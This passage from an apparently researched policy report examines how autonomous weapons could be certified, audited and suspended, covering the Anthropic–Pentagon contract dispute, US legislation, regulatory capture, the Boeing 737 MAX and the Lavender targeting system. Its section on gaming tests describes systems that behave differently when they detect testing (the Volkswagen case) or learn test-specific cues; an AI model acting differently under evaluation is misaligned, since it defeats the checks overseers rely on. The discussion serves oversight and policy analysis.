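Anderson and colleagues oppose a ban. They expect people who have learned to trust self-driving cars to demand similar technology in war, and they think the outcome depends largely on whether the systems work "and how well". Cummings has a similar view of what matters, but Anderson and colleagues would leave the question to existing law, under which each state judges its own evidence.

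### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the two defaults conflicted in a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon demanded in the autumn of 2025 that the company permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. The Pentagon's wording would have allowed any use that no law forbade, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons until the technology was good enough.

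Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons rested mainly on reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted the company's offer to work together on improving their reliability. The next day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because current models were too unreliable, and to mass surveillance because it violated fundamental rights.

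Amodei's concerns went beyond reliability. He also wrote that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not exist yet, and that without oversight nobody can rely on them to show the critical judgement of trained troops. The court's order records that Anthropic thought giving up its restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values", and that a January essay by Amodei called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent totalitarianism. A lower error rate would not remove a fear of how governments might use the weapons. Still, the objection in the company's two public statements is explicitly about current systems, which makes it much closer to Cummings's position than to that of Human Rights Watch.

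Neither statement gives an error rate, a baseline for comparison or a threshold, so the Pentagon could not tell from them what evidence would end the objection. Anthropic's judgement still deserves some weight, because the company knew how its models fail and was risking an agreement worth up to $200 million. But a supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard. The court found that the restriction was purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable, but told it that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them.

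When Anthropic refused to give way, Hegseth designated it a risk to the military supply chain under two laws, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. In August the district court in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism, but noted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the risk that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down and cause military operations to fail.

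Both cases concern how the government treated the company, and neither court had to decide whether a language model is reliable enough to choose targets. But the appeals court's reasoning bears on who decides when the evidence is uncertain. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, which leaves the judgement with the head of the department that wants to use it. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and in late November Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would.

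## Who would certify autonomous weapons, and how a certificate would be enforced

After the army has tested its road-patrolling drone, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough, and someone has to stop the drone from firing by itself if it performs worse in the field than it did in testing. Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a weapon meets a stated standard in an approved context. If the army can secretly certify its own weapon for as long as it likes, a performance standard restricts it very little.

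### National weapons reviews

The closest thing most countries have to certification is the weapons review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but only a small minority are publicly known to have a standing review procedure. The Protocol does not require states to publish their reviews, and hardly any do. Sweden has used a committee of lawyers, officers, doctors and engineers to conduct its reviews since the 1970s, while in the United States military lawyers in each armed service conduct them.

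When lawyers review a new bullet, they can look at measurements of the wounds it causes. Whether an autonomous anti-tank drone is lawful depends on how often it mistakes lorries for tanks, and the lawyers have to get that number from someone who has tested it. Formal certification of autonomous systems seems to be uncommon. In a 2025 survey, 24% of the systems had been certified, but the sample was small, so the true share could be quite different.

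### Pentagon Directive 3000.09

The United States has the most detailed public procedure. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, requires senior officials to review most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, in addition to the ordinary legal review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development begins. A second review takes place before the armed forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.

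At the first review, developers must show that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The weapon must attack only within the time and area its operators intend, and if it cannot, it must break off or ask for instructions. Developers also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests that include enemy interference. At the second review, they must show that the weapon did what it should in those tests and that its operators have suitable training and procedures.

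The directive requires testing to a "sufficient standard" given the harm an unintended attack could do. It sets no error rate and requires no comparison with human operators. The officials could approve or reject the road drone, with its 3% error rate, and comply with the directive either way.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. The largest group is semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks, such as the Phalanx, are exempt if they fire only at objects, not people. Weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment are exempt too. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review, but not the legal one, for urgent military need, which an army at war will often be able to claim.

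The 2023 version was still in use in July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But the reviewers may soon have many more weapons to review. On 30 September, Defence Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. It is supposed to begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The mission statement Vincent quotes is about building unmanned weapons quickly and cheaply, and does not mention testing.

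### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy, would put a version of this procedure into law. Section 1647, in the text on Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would make it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight. The bill would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", a narrower ban than the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) suggests. It would forbid little until someone defines the appropriate level.

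The bill does not define human judgment, although it sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment" based on the risk to life if they fail. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk, and Level 2 covers those that pose a moderate or high risk. The levels determine how much testing a weapon needs, but neither specifies what a person has to decide. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon and stop it, but only "when appropriate given system design", so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by designing a weapon that operators cannot stop.

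The bill is stricter on testing. Weapons must function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt, and be robust enough "to minimize failures". Operators would be tested regularly on identifying targets without the machine. The committee wants operators to be able to take over when the machine fails, but the test results could also give the routine measurement of operators' errors that a performance standard needs.

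The bill also changes who decides. The directive requires three officials to agree. Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering reviews the weapon both times, after consulting the vice chairman, and the defence secretary can give the task to someone else. Since the under secretary is in charge of developing new military technology, the reviewer could be judging a favourite project. A defence secretary who expected a refusal could also choose a more agreeable reviewer.

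The bill treats terminal guidance, which steers a weapon in the last phase of flight, inconsistently. One clause exempts a weapon that homes in on a target a person has individually designated, as long as it does not choose between possible targets. This is reasonable because the person has already chosen. But the bill's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes any weapon that would qualify "solely" because its terminal guidance finds and tracks a "target class" an operator has designated. The road drone's target class is tanks. If its manufacturer could present the search for tanks as terminal guidance, the drone would need no review, even though it meets the UN experts' draft definition of an autonomous weapon.

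The last and potentially largest gap is a clause saying that nothing in the section is meant to prevent the rapid development and deployment of military AI in a crisis, conflict or war. The Pentagon could cite this clause whenever a review threatened to delay a weapon it wanted for a war. The whole section is also temporary, lasting until the technology matures enough to need less oversight, but the bill gives no test of maturity.

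### The performance standard that the committee dropped

An earlier draft did contain such a test. Much of the committee's text comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which the Democratic U.S. senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced two days before the committee finished its work. Their bill required continuous human oversight but allowed exceptions for weapons that no operator continuously monitors. To grant one, the defence secretary would have had to find, after a full review, that the weapon was "safer and more reliable for the intended use" than approved alternatives under continuous human supervision. The secretary would then have notified the defence committees in Congress, any of which could have blocked the exception by objecting within 30 days.

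This was effectively a performance standard. It required comparison with the best supervised weapon available, not with a tired crew working without software, and it limited the finding to an intended use. It put the burden of proof on the Pentagon and gave people outside the Pentagon a veto. But it didn't specify a margin, an amount of testing or a way to weigh wrongful attacks against missed targets. A secretary could have called a drone safer because it exposed fewer American operators to danger.

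Another flaw was that the exception would have freed a qualifying weapon from the section's main requirements, including the renewal of its approval every three years. If the road drone had passed in May and the enemy had started disguising tanks as lorries in June, the exception would not have required the Pentagon to test it again. The committee removed the exception. It also removed a power to waive updated legal reviews during a conflict, but it added the broader clause about crises and war.

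### The testing office and its budget

The bill puts the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in charge of ensuring that the weapons work as expected. Congress created this office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The Senate confirms the director, who reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. The services run most of the tests, while the office approves the test plans for important programmes and assesses the results. Its reports have revealed embarrassing problems in many programmes, but the office cannot stop a programme by itself.

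Senator Mark Kelly proposed giving it that power in the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on 4 June. Under the bill, the Pentagon could not field a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human supervision unless the director certified it. An independent team would first have to try to jam, deceive and manipulate the weapon. The director would test it again after any significant software update or change in its surroundings, and would publish benchmarks for reliability and for how well people and machines perform together. The committee adopted substantial parts of Kelly's bill, including the incident repository, but not the director's veto.

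The committee's bill would expand the office's work to include autonomous weapons and the software that helps people choose targets. But the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Hegseth had already ordered its staff reduced to 46 people in 2025, about half the previous number. With a third of its money, the office would have to examine fewer weapons or rely more heavily on what the services told it.

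Neither the bill nor the cut was final by early December. The Senate committee approved its text by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, 2026). The House committee had approved its own version a week earlier (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), and the two chambers have to agree on a single text. On 14 July the full Senate voted 50 to 46 in favour of beginning debate, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Congress was still considering what to put in the bill on 3 December (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, 2026).

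The office's funding depends on a separate spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026). The bill was still a draft on 15 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund.

### Four possible certifiers

| Certifier | Independence | Access to secret data | Expertise | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The armed service itself | Low | Full | High | Strong, but the service rarely wants to use it |
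| A testing office in the defence ministry | Moderate | Nearly full | High, if it keeps its staff | Only if a law grants it |
| A civilian licensing body | High | Depends on the ministry's cooperation | It would have to hire or train experts | Strong in peacetime, doubtful in war |
| An international or alliance body | High | Poor, though better among allies | Depends on what members contribute | Only if members agree to be bound |

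An armed service has good reason to look hard for false negatives, which endanger its own soldiers, but much less reason to look for false positives. Its own reviews are therefore weakest at catching the errors that a performance standard is mainly meant to limit.

A testing office in the ministry has access to almost all the information the service has, and it is not responsible for winning battles with the weapon. Britain went further than the United States after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review blamed failures in how the ministry and its contractors had managed safety, and in 2010 the ministry set up a Military Aviation Authority, separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft, to regulate their safety. But such an office still belongs to the organisation it checks, so a minister who dislikes its findings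 can cut its budget, as the American example suggests.

Civil aviation has a stronger model, in which a public regulator certifies each type of aircraft, approves important changes and can ground every aircraft of that type. The director of a similar body for weapons could refuse a certificate without risking a career in the ministry. But military aircraft are largely outside the civil system, and a weapons regulator would lack one of that system's main advantages, which is that airliner crashes are public. Often only the army knows that a drone attacked the wrong lorry. The regulator would also draw its experts from a small group of manufacturers and former officers, so it too could be captured by those it regulates.

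Outsiders would trust an international body most, but states would be least likely to show it the evidence. A state that revealed which lorries its drone mistakes for tanks would show its enemies how to deceive it. Allies keep fewer secrets from one another, and they have their own reason to care about errors, since the Patriot's false positives in 2003 included a British aircraft. NATO already sets common technical standards for ammunition. A joint centre could do the same for target recognition, which would help small countries that can't afford thousands of trials. Certification among allies would still leave open what rival states could check from outside.

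The most workable choice for a large military power is probably an office like the American one, with Kelly's veto and a budget that the ministry can't cut on its own. A few outsiders with security clearances could examine a sample of its certificates and report to the legislature. This arrangement would give up some independence in exchange for access to the data. Without that access, a certifier can do little more than read the manufacturer's summary.

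### Records and incident reports

To enforce a certificate, somebody has to know what the weapon did. The Senate committee's bill requires records of target selection data, the weapon's reasoning and the operators' actions, detailed enough for a later review, but only as far as practicable. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its records unless it transmits them first, and it may be unable to transmit if the enemy is jamming the link. A standard could require the drone to send the last images before impact whenever it can, and count any attack without a record as unexplained.

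The bill would also create a central repository of incidents. Units would have to report malfunctions, unexpected behaviour and cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. Near misses are worth including because they are more common than wrongful attacks and reveal the same faults.

But an army can't calculate an error rate from incident reports alone. To enforce a threshold, it would also need to record the vehicles that the drone detected but didn't attack, and check a random sample of them.

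The committee wants the repository to follow the example of aviation, where safety reporting works partly because crews who report honest mistakes have some protection from punishment. Using the same reports to suspend a weapon or sue its maker conflicts with this approach, because a unit that likes its drones will report less if each report might lead to their suspension. The weapon's automatic logs are a better basis for suspension, and the certifier should receive them directly, because the unit might delay or edit them.

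### Suspension

The obvious rule, suspending the certificate when errors in the field exceed the threshold, can suspend good drones as well as bad ones. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the drone meets 100 civilian vehicles a month on its one road, so the army suspends the certificate after any month with 6 or more wrongful attacks. If the drone's true error rate is 9%, the chance of a suspension in the first month is about 90%. If the true rate is 3%, the chance is 8% in any given month, but the chance of at least one suspension over a year is 64%.

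Raising the limit to 9 wrongful attacks reduces the chance of a false alarm over the year to about 4%. It also reduces the chance of catching the bad drone in the first month to 55%, and each month it goes uncaught, the bad drone makes about 9 wrongful attacks, compared with 3 for the good drone.

Either rule fails if the army does not notice its mistakes. If it recognises only half of the bad drone's wrongful attacks, the apparent error rate is 4.5%, within the standard. The stricter rule, with its limit of 6, then has only about a 30% chance of catching the drone in the first month. This is a strong reason to let residents, aid organisations, journalists and others outside the chain of command report wrongful attacks. Journalists, for example, exposed the mistake in the Kabul strike.

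A false alarm does less harm if suspension does not ground the drone. It could keep flying and finding tanks while an operator approves each strike. Strikes would be slower, and the drone could not attack where the enemy jams the link, but the army could still use it to watch the road. Engineers could build this in by making autonomous firing depend on a digital key that expires after, say, three months unless the certifier renews it. The certifier could then suspend autonomous firing without the army's agreement by declining to renew the key. A determined government could bypass the key, but someone would have to give the order, and investigators could identify that person.

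### Certificates after a software update

Under the Senate committee's bill, an approval lasts three years and covers any "substantially similar variant". If the manufacturer updates the software every month, the drone will be 36 versions past the approved one by the end of that period. The bill requires appropriate testing of later changes, at the direction of the testing office, but does not cancel the approval during that testing. Kelly's bill explicitly requires retesting after a significant update but does not say who decides which updates are significant, and if manufacturers decide, they will classify few updates that way.

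A certificate could name one version of the software and lapse when anybody changes the parts that recognise targets or decide when to fire. Changes to target recognition would need new trials, while a correction to the radio or the battery display would need only a quick check that nothing else had changed.

This rule can delay improvements that save lives. If engineers discover that the drone mistakes one model of excavator for a tank, the fault remains until retesting is finished. The certifier could allow a temporary change that only makes the weapon more cautious, such as an instruction not to fire at anything resembling that excavator, and require full trials before lifting the restriction.

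### Who pays for a wrongful attack

A manufacturer that loses a certificate also loses future sales, but this doesn't help the people its drone has already hit. Cummings proposes ending the indemnity of American manufacturers so that they would have to pay for accidents as well.

Ending indemnity would not be enough, because the government then covers only damages a company owes, and victims' suits in American courts usually fail before the company owes anything. Contractors who follow government specifications have immunity under a Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). Courts also reject many claims that arise from combat. Families of people killed on the Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's air-defence system, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 1992. Congress would therefore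 have to limit contractors' immunity too.

The case against holding manufacturers liable is fairly strong. A manufacturer does not decide where an army sends its drones, and should not have to pay because an officer launched one in fog. Small companies might be unable to get insurance, which would leave the market to a few large ones. A company that fears lawsuits may hide faults that it would otherwise report. The Supreme Court also argued in *Boyle* that contractors would raise their prices to cover the risk, and the government would end up paying.

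The point about prices holds if the government reimburses whatever the company pays. It is weaker if they agree on a price in advance, because the government then pays for the errors it agreed to accept and the company still gains from reducing them. Suppose the company owes $100,000 for each wrongful attack and the certificate assumes an error rate of 3%. If the drone encounters 1,000 civilian vehicles, the company expects 30 wrongful attacks and adds $3 million to its price. If the true error rate is 9%, the company pays $9 million and loses $6 million. If its engineers get the rate down to 2%, it pays $2 million and keeps $1 million.

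The company could be liable only for attacks inside the approved context and for faults it concealed, with the state responsible for everything else. Victims should be able to claim from the state in either case, because someone whose lorry was hit on a road near the front cannot find out whether the software or the officer was at fault. The state could then recover the money from the company. To defend itself, the company would need the drone's logs, which the army that launched it would hold.

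## How tests can be gamed and certifiers captured

Once a drone needs a certificate before it can fire by itself, its manufacturer and the army both gain from a better test score, even if the drone is no safer. A measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people gain by scoring well on it, which is called the Goodhart effect after the economist Charles Goodhart. Governments have often met this problem, because they have long used performance standards for engines, medicine bottles and buildings. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), the law professor Cary Coglianese writes that the supposed superiority of such standards is largely theoretical and that we know surprisingly little about how they work in practice.

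### Four ways to raise a score

A manufacturer can tune its product to a test it knows. In the 1990s, American regulators tested lorry engines in a laboratory at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but after some time on the open road their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix, which made the engines more responsive and much dirtier. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash report more than a million tons of excess nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. Volkswagen later used a similar method for nearly seven years. Its cars ran cleanly when they detected laboratory equipment but emitted more than 40 times the legal limit on the road.

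A drone manufacturer could do this without meaning to, so a ban on cheating would not prevent it. If the army always tests on the same range with the same dozen rusting tanks, the software may learn to identify tanks by their rust. It would then score very well on the range but attack rusty lorries on the road.

Another way to game a test is to choose easy conditions. Suppose a drone mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks in full daylight and 9% at dusk. If nine-tenths of the test is in full daylight and the rest at dusk, the measured rate is 1.8%, slightly better than the rested crew's 2%. If half of the real patrols are at dusk, the rate is 5%, no better than the tired crew's. Reporting each condition separately prevents this, provided the scoring rule is sound. REBAR's rule, for example, could let a drone raise its score by failing an easy task.

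Manufacturers can also reduce the errors a test measures by increasing others. American regulators once required medicine bottles that children could not open. Many adults struggled to open them too, so they left the caps off, and the risk of poisoning increased. A weapons standard that counted only wrongful attacks could similarly backfire, because commanders with an overcautious drone might go back to using artillery. Tests can also miss dangers to people unlike the test subjects. The first American air bags passed tests that used dummies the size of an average man, then killed children and smaller adults in minor accidents. A drone tested only with adult actors might likewise fail to recognize children.

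The last method is to stretch the approved context after the system has passed its test. Suppose the certificate covers three models of tank on an open road. When the fighting moves into a village, an officer reasons that the main street is a road too. A month later, headquarters adds armoured personnel carriers to the target list because they look much like tanks. Each step seems small, and everyone still quotes the original error rate. Richard and colleagues distinguish the evidence that a test produces from the argument that connects it to a system in use. In this example, the argument fails even though the evidence is still sound.

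### Capture in defence

In regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. This can happen without bribery, because officials who get their information from a company, and perhaps their next job too, can easily come to see its problems as their own.

Defence certifiers are unusually exposed to capture. The ministry that certifies a weapon has usually ordered and paid for it, so refusing the certificate means admitting it wasted the money. The manufacturer wrote the software and knows its faults best, so the ministry depends on the company's data. Outside critics cannot check the results, because both the weapon and the images used to test it are secret.

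War adds pressure to approve weapons, and a threat in peacetime can too. In a memo of 5 November 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth told senior American officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to the task force that coordinates those weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, adds that completed legal reviews now reach the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. Drones over military bases are a danger, and weapons aimed at them raise fewer problems than weapons aimed at people. But the memo creates a record against officials who refuse a request, and Vincent mentions no similar record for officials who approve a faulty weapon.

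### The Boeing 737 MAX

In a well-documented civil case, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people. After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed both Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

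Under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus, Boeing updated a design from the 1960s. The new version had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor failed, the software could keep pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

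The FAA delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer's own employees. In 2013 one of these employees at Boeing agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. In 2016 an employee in the same role asked about faulty sensor data and repeated activation. Nobody told the FAA about either issue, and neither led to adequate changes in the design.

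Boeing also assumed that pilots would deal with any malfunction, although most did not know MCAS existed. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. In Boeing's simulator, a test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test, and no rule required it to.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the system, but the captain left this out of the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew in the same aircraft counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

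The committee's staff called the FAA's failure "regulatory capture". They described cases, not all involving the MAX, in which FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. In a draft internal survey, 49% of the FAA employees who responded believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43% thought it delegated too much to industry.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general was more restrained in 2021, finding that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the arrangement did not make Boeing's delegated staff independent enough. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. Some of the failure may therefore have been due to ignorance rather than favouritism, but a regulator too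 small to do its own analysis still has to trust the company's.

### How far the case applies to weapons

Of the lessons from the 737 MAX, the one about delegation applies most directly to autonomous weapons, because a ministry that cannot hire enough software engineers will be tempted to let the manufacturer's staff check the drone. The lesson about variants applies too. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737, and the Senate committee's bill would let one approval of a weapon cover any "substantially similar variant". Boeing also assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. For any weapon whose safety depends on an operator's veto, the certifier has to measure how quickly real operators react.

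Several things that exposed Boeing's failures would be absent for an autonomous weapon. Nobody can hide the crash of an airliner. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did, but no foreign regulator can ground another country's drones. Airlines could also buy from Airbus and passengers could refuse to fly, but the people on the road are not the drone's customers.

Two crashes of a new airliner in five months were extraordinary, so investigators immediately looked for a common cause. A certificate that accepts wrongful attacks on 3% of civilian vehicles makes such attacks routine. A faulty drone would only add to their number, and the army might take months to notice the fault. A captured weapons regulator could therefore probably hide its mistakes for longer than the FAA did.

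### Lavender and nominal human approval

A human control rule can be abused in the same way, because approval can become a formality. The best-known reported example is Lavender, software that the Israeli military used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, since people approved the strikes. TRANSCEND Media Service's *Lavender* (2024) reprints the main account, an investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call that relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

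According to these officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants, and marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, which is where the reported error rate of about 10% comes from. The army then let officers act on the software's choices without examining the evidence behind them.

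The reported 20 seconds per approval comes from a single senior officer, whom Abraham calls B. He used the time to check that the target was a man, because the army assumed the militant groups had no women in their military wings. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. The IDF said it did not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It also said that its directives required analysts to verify each target independently, and that its procedures required a separate assessment of the civilian harm expected from attacking each one.

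Some of this is compatible with the officers' account, since soldiers do not always follow directives. The denial that any software predicts who is a militant is harder to accept, because in a 2023 lecture the head of an Israeli military data science centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the reports unless the military opens its systems to them. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) nevertheless concluded that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

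If the officers are right, the 10% figure is also less informative than it looks. It is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, which would be about 3,700 of the 37,000. If the sample contained 300 people, the true share could be from about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people. The staff may also have counted some civilians as correct identifications, because "affiliated with Hamas" is broader than "lawful target".

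The rate also applies only to the threshold and definition in use when the staff took the sample. B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. At times they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software then marked police officers and civil defence workers. An approved context could be stretched in the same way, although nobody had approved one here. The score also did not count harm to the target's family and neighbours. Two of the officers said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so even a perfect score would not have prevented much of the reported harm.

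The human check could not make up for this. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 people takes about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person, and checking the target's sex cannot catch a man whom the software marked by mistake. A rule that only required a person to approve each strike would have permitted all of it. Approval apparently used to involve more scrutiny. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* quotes the Guardian's sources, who said that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser signed it off. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the sources came under pressure to find targets faster.

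Lavender does not support the case for performance standards either. According to the officers, the army stopped checking the software's choices because the software had done well on a test. The test did not compare the software with humans and had no independent examiner, and the army could change the threshold afterwards. B. defended the result with one of Arkin's arguments, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

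### Measuring human control

States could write a stricter human control rule, but people could game its requirements too. If operators have to spend at least a minute on each file, some will open the file and wait for the minute to pass.

A numerical score has the same weakness. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose grading human control of cyber weapons on how well the state can understand, predict, override and audit the weapon, and on how much time it has to intervene. Time counts for only 10% of the score. A weapon with full marks on everything else would score 0.90 and clear one of the paper's thresholds, 0.875, even if nobody had time to intervene. Nayak and colleagues call their weights illustrative and recommend also checking each component separately, which would catch this case.

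A better test would measure whether operators reject wrong targets. An army could secretly add files on known civilians to the operators' queue, block any strike on those people, and count how many files the operators reject. If they approve 95 out of 100, their approval is a formality, however long they take over it. The planted files have to look like real ones, because operators who learn to spot them will be careful only with those.

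### Tests that are harder to game

A certifier can make tuning much harder by keeping the test scenes secret and using each only once. Engineers still need to know what the drone got wrong, so the certifier could describe a fault, such as mistaking excavators for tanks, without releasing the images. Secret scenes would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because its cars detected the test equipment. To catch a drone that behaves differently under test, examiners have to test it on what looks like an ordinary patrol.

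Independent test teams address the problem of delegation if the certifier chooses and pays them. They need the manufacturer's complete test history, including the failures. The House committee's staff thought Boeing's ten-second result was a strong reason to require companies to disclose such tests. A company required to disclose tests might avoid running ones that could embarrass it, so the team also needs its own drones and enough time to use them. Even then, the company can interfere. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was recertifying the MAX after the crashes.

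Field audits check the weapon that soldiers actually use. Volkswagen's deception came to light because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015). No such group could borrow an army's drone, so auditors would need security clearance and the right to pick drones from front-line units without notice. They could then fly the drones, with weapons disabled, past vehicles they had placed themselves.

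Such an audit is good at finding large discrepancies. Suppose a certificate is based on a rate of one mistake per 1,000 civilian vehicles, but the true rate is 4%, which is 40 times higher. An audit with 100 vehicles has a 98% chance of finding at least one mistake, compared with about 10% if the certificate is accurate. Gradual decline is harder to detect, since it would take several hundred vehicles to establish a rise from 3% to 5%. The auditors would also compare the drone's settings with those on the certificate, which would immediately reveal a lowered threshold.

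Scoring the outcomes of real strikes is the most direct remedy, because it measures the harm itself. It is also the easiest to corrupt if the unit that fired does the scoring, since an officer can lower the weapon's recorded error rate by listing every dead man as a fighter. Investigators from outside the unit should therefore examine a random sample of strikes, including some that nobody has complained about. As the IDF pointed out in its reply, hindsight is not the legal test, so a single bad outcome does not prove a fault, but a high rate of bad outcomes over a hundred strikes is much harder to explain away.

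### When performance standards have worked

Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, does not want governments to abandon performance standards, but advises them to examine the alternatives just as closely, including how they would enforce each one. Regulators have sometimes corrected flawed tests. The first versions of the American rules for medicine bottles and air bags did harm, but after people noticed it, regulators eventually required bottles that adults could open and children could not, and they now test air bags with dummies of different sizes.

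The rules failed for longer where nobody checked the results. Drivers could not see that their engines polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. In New Zealand, a performance-based building code contributed to a crisis of leaky, mouldy buildings, perhaps nearly 90,000 of them. The M85, a cluster submunition, also did far better in tests than in war. According to The Regulatory Review, performance-based regulation can only be as good as the regulator's ability to monitor outcomes. For the road-patrolling drone, that means someone outside the army must be able to reach the road, find out what the drone hit and count the mistakes.

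## Performance thresholds in the law on landmines and cluster munitions

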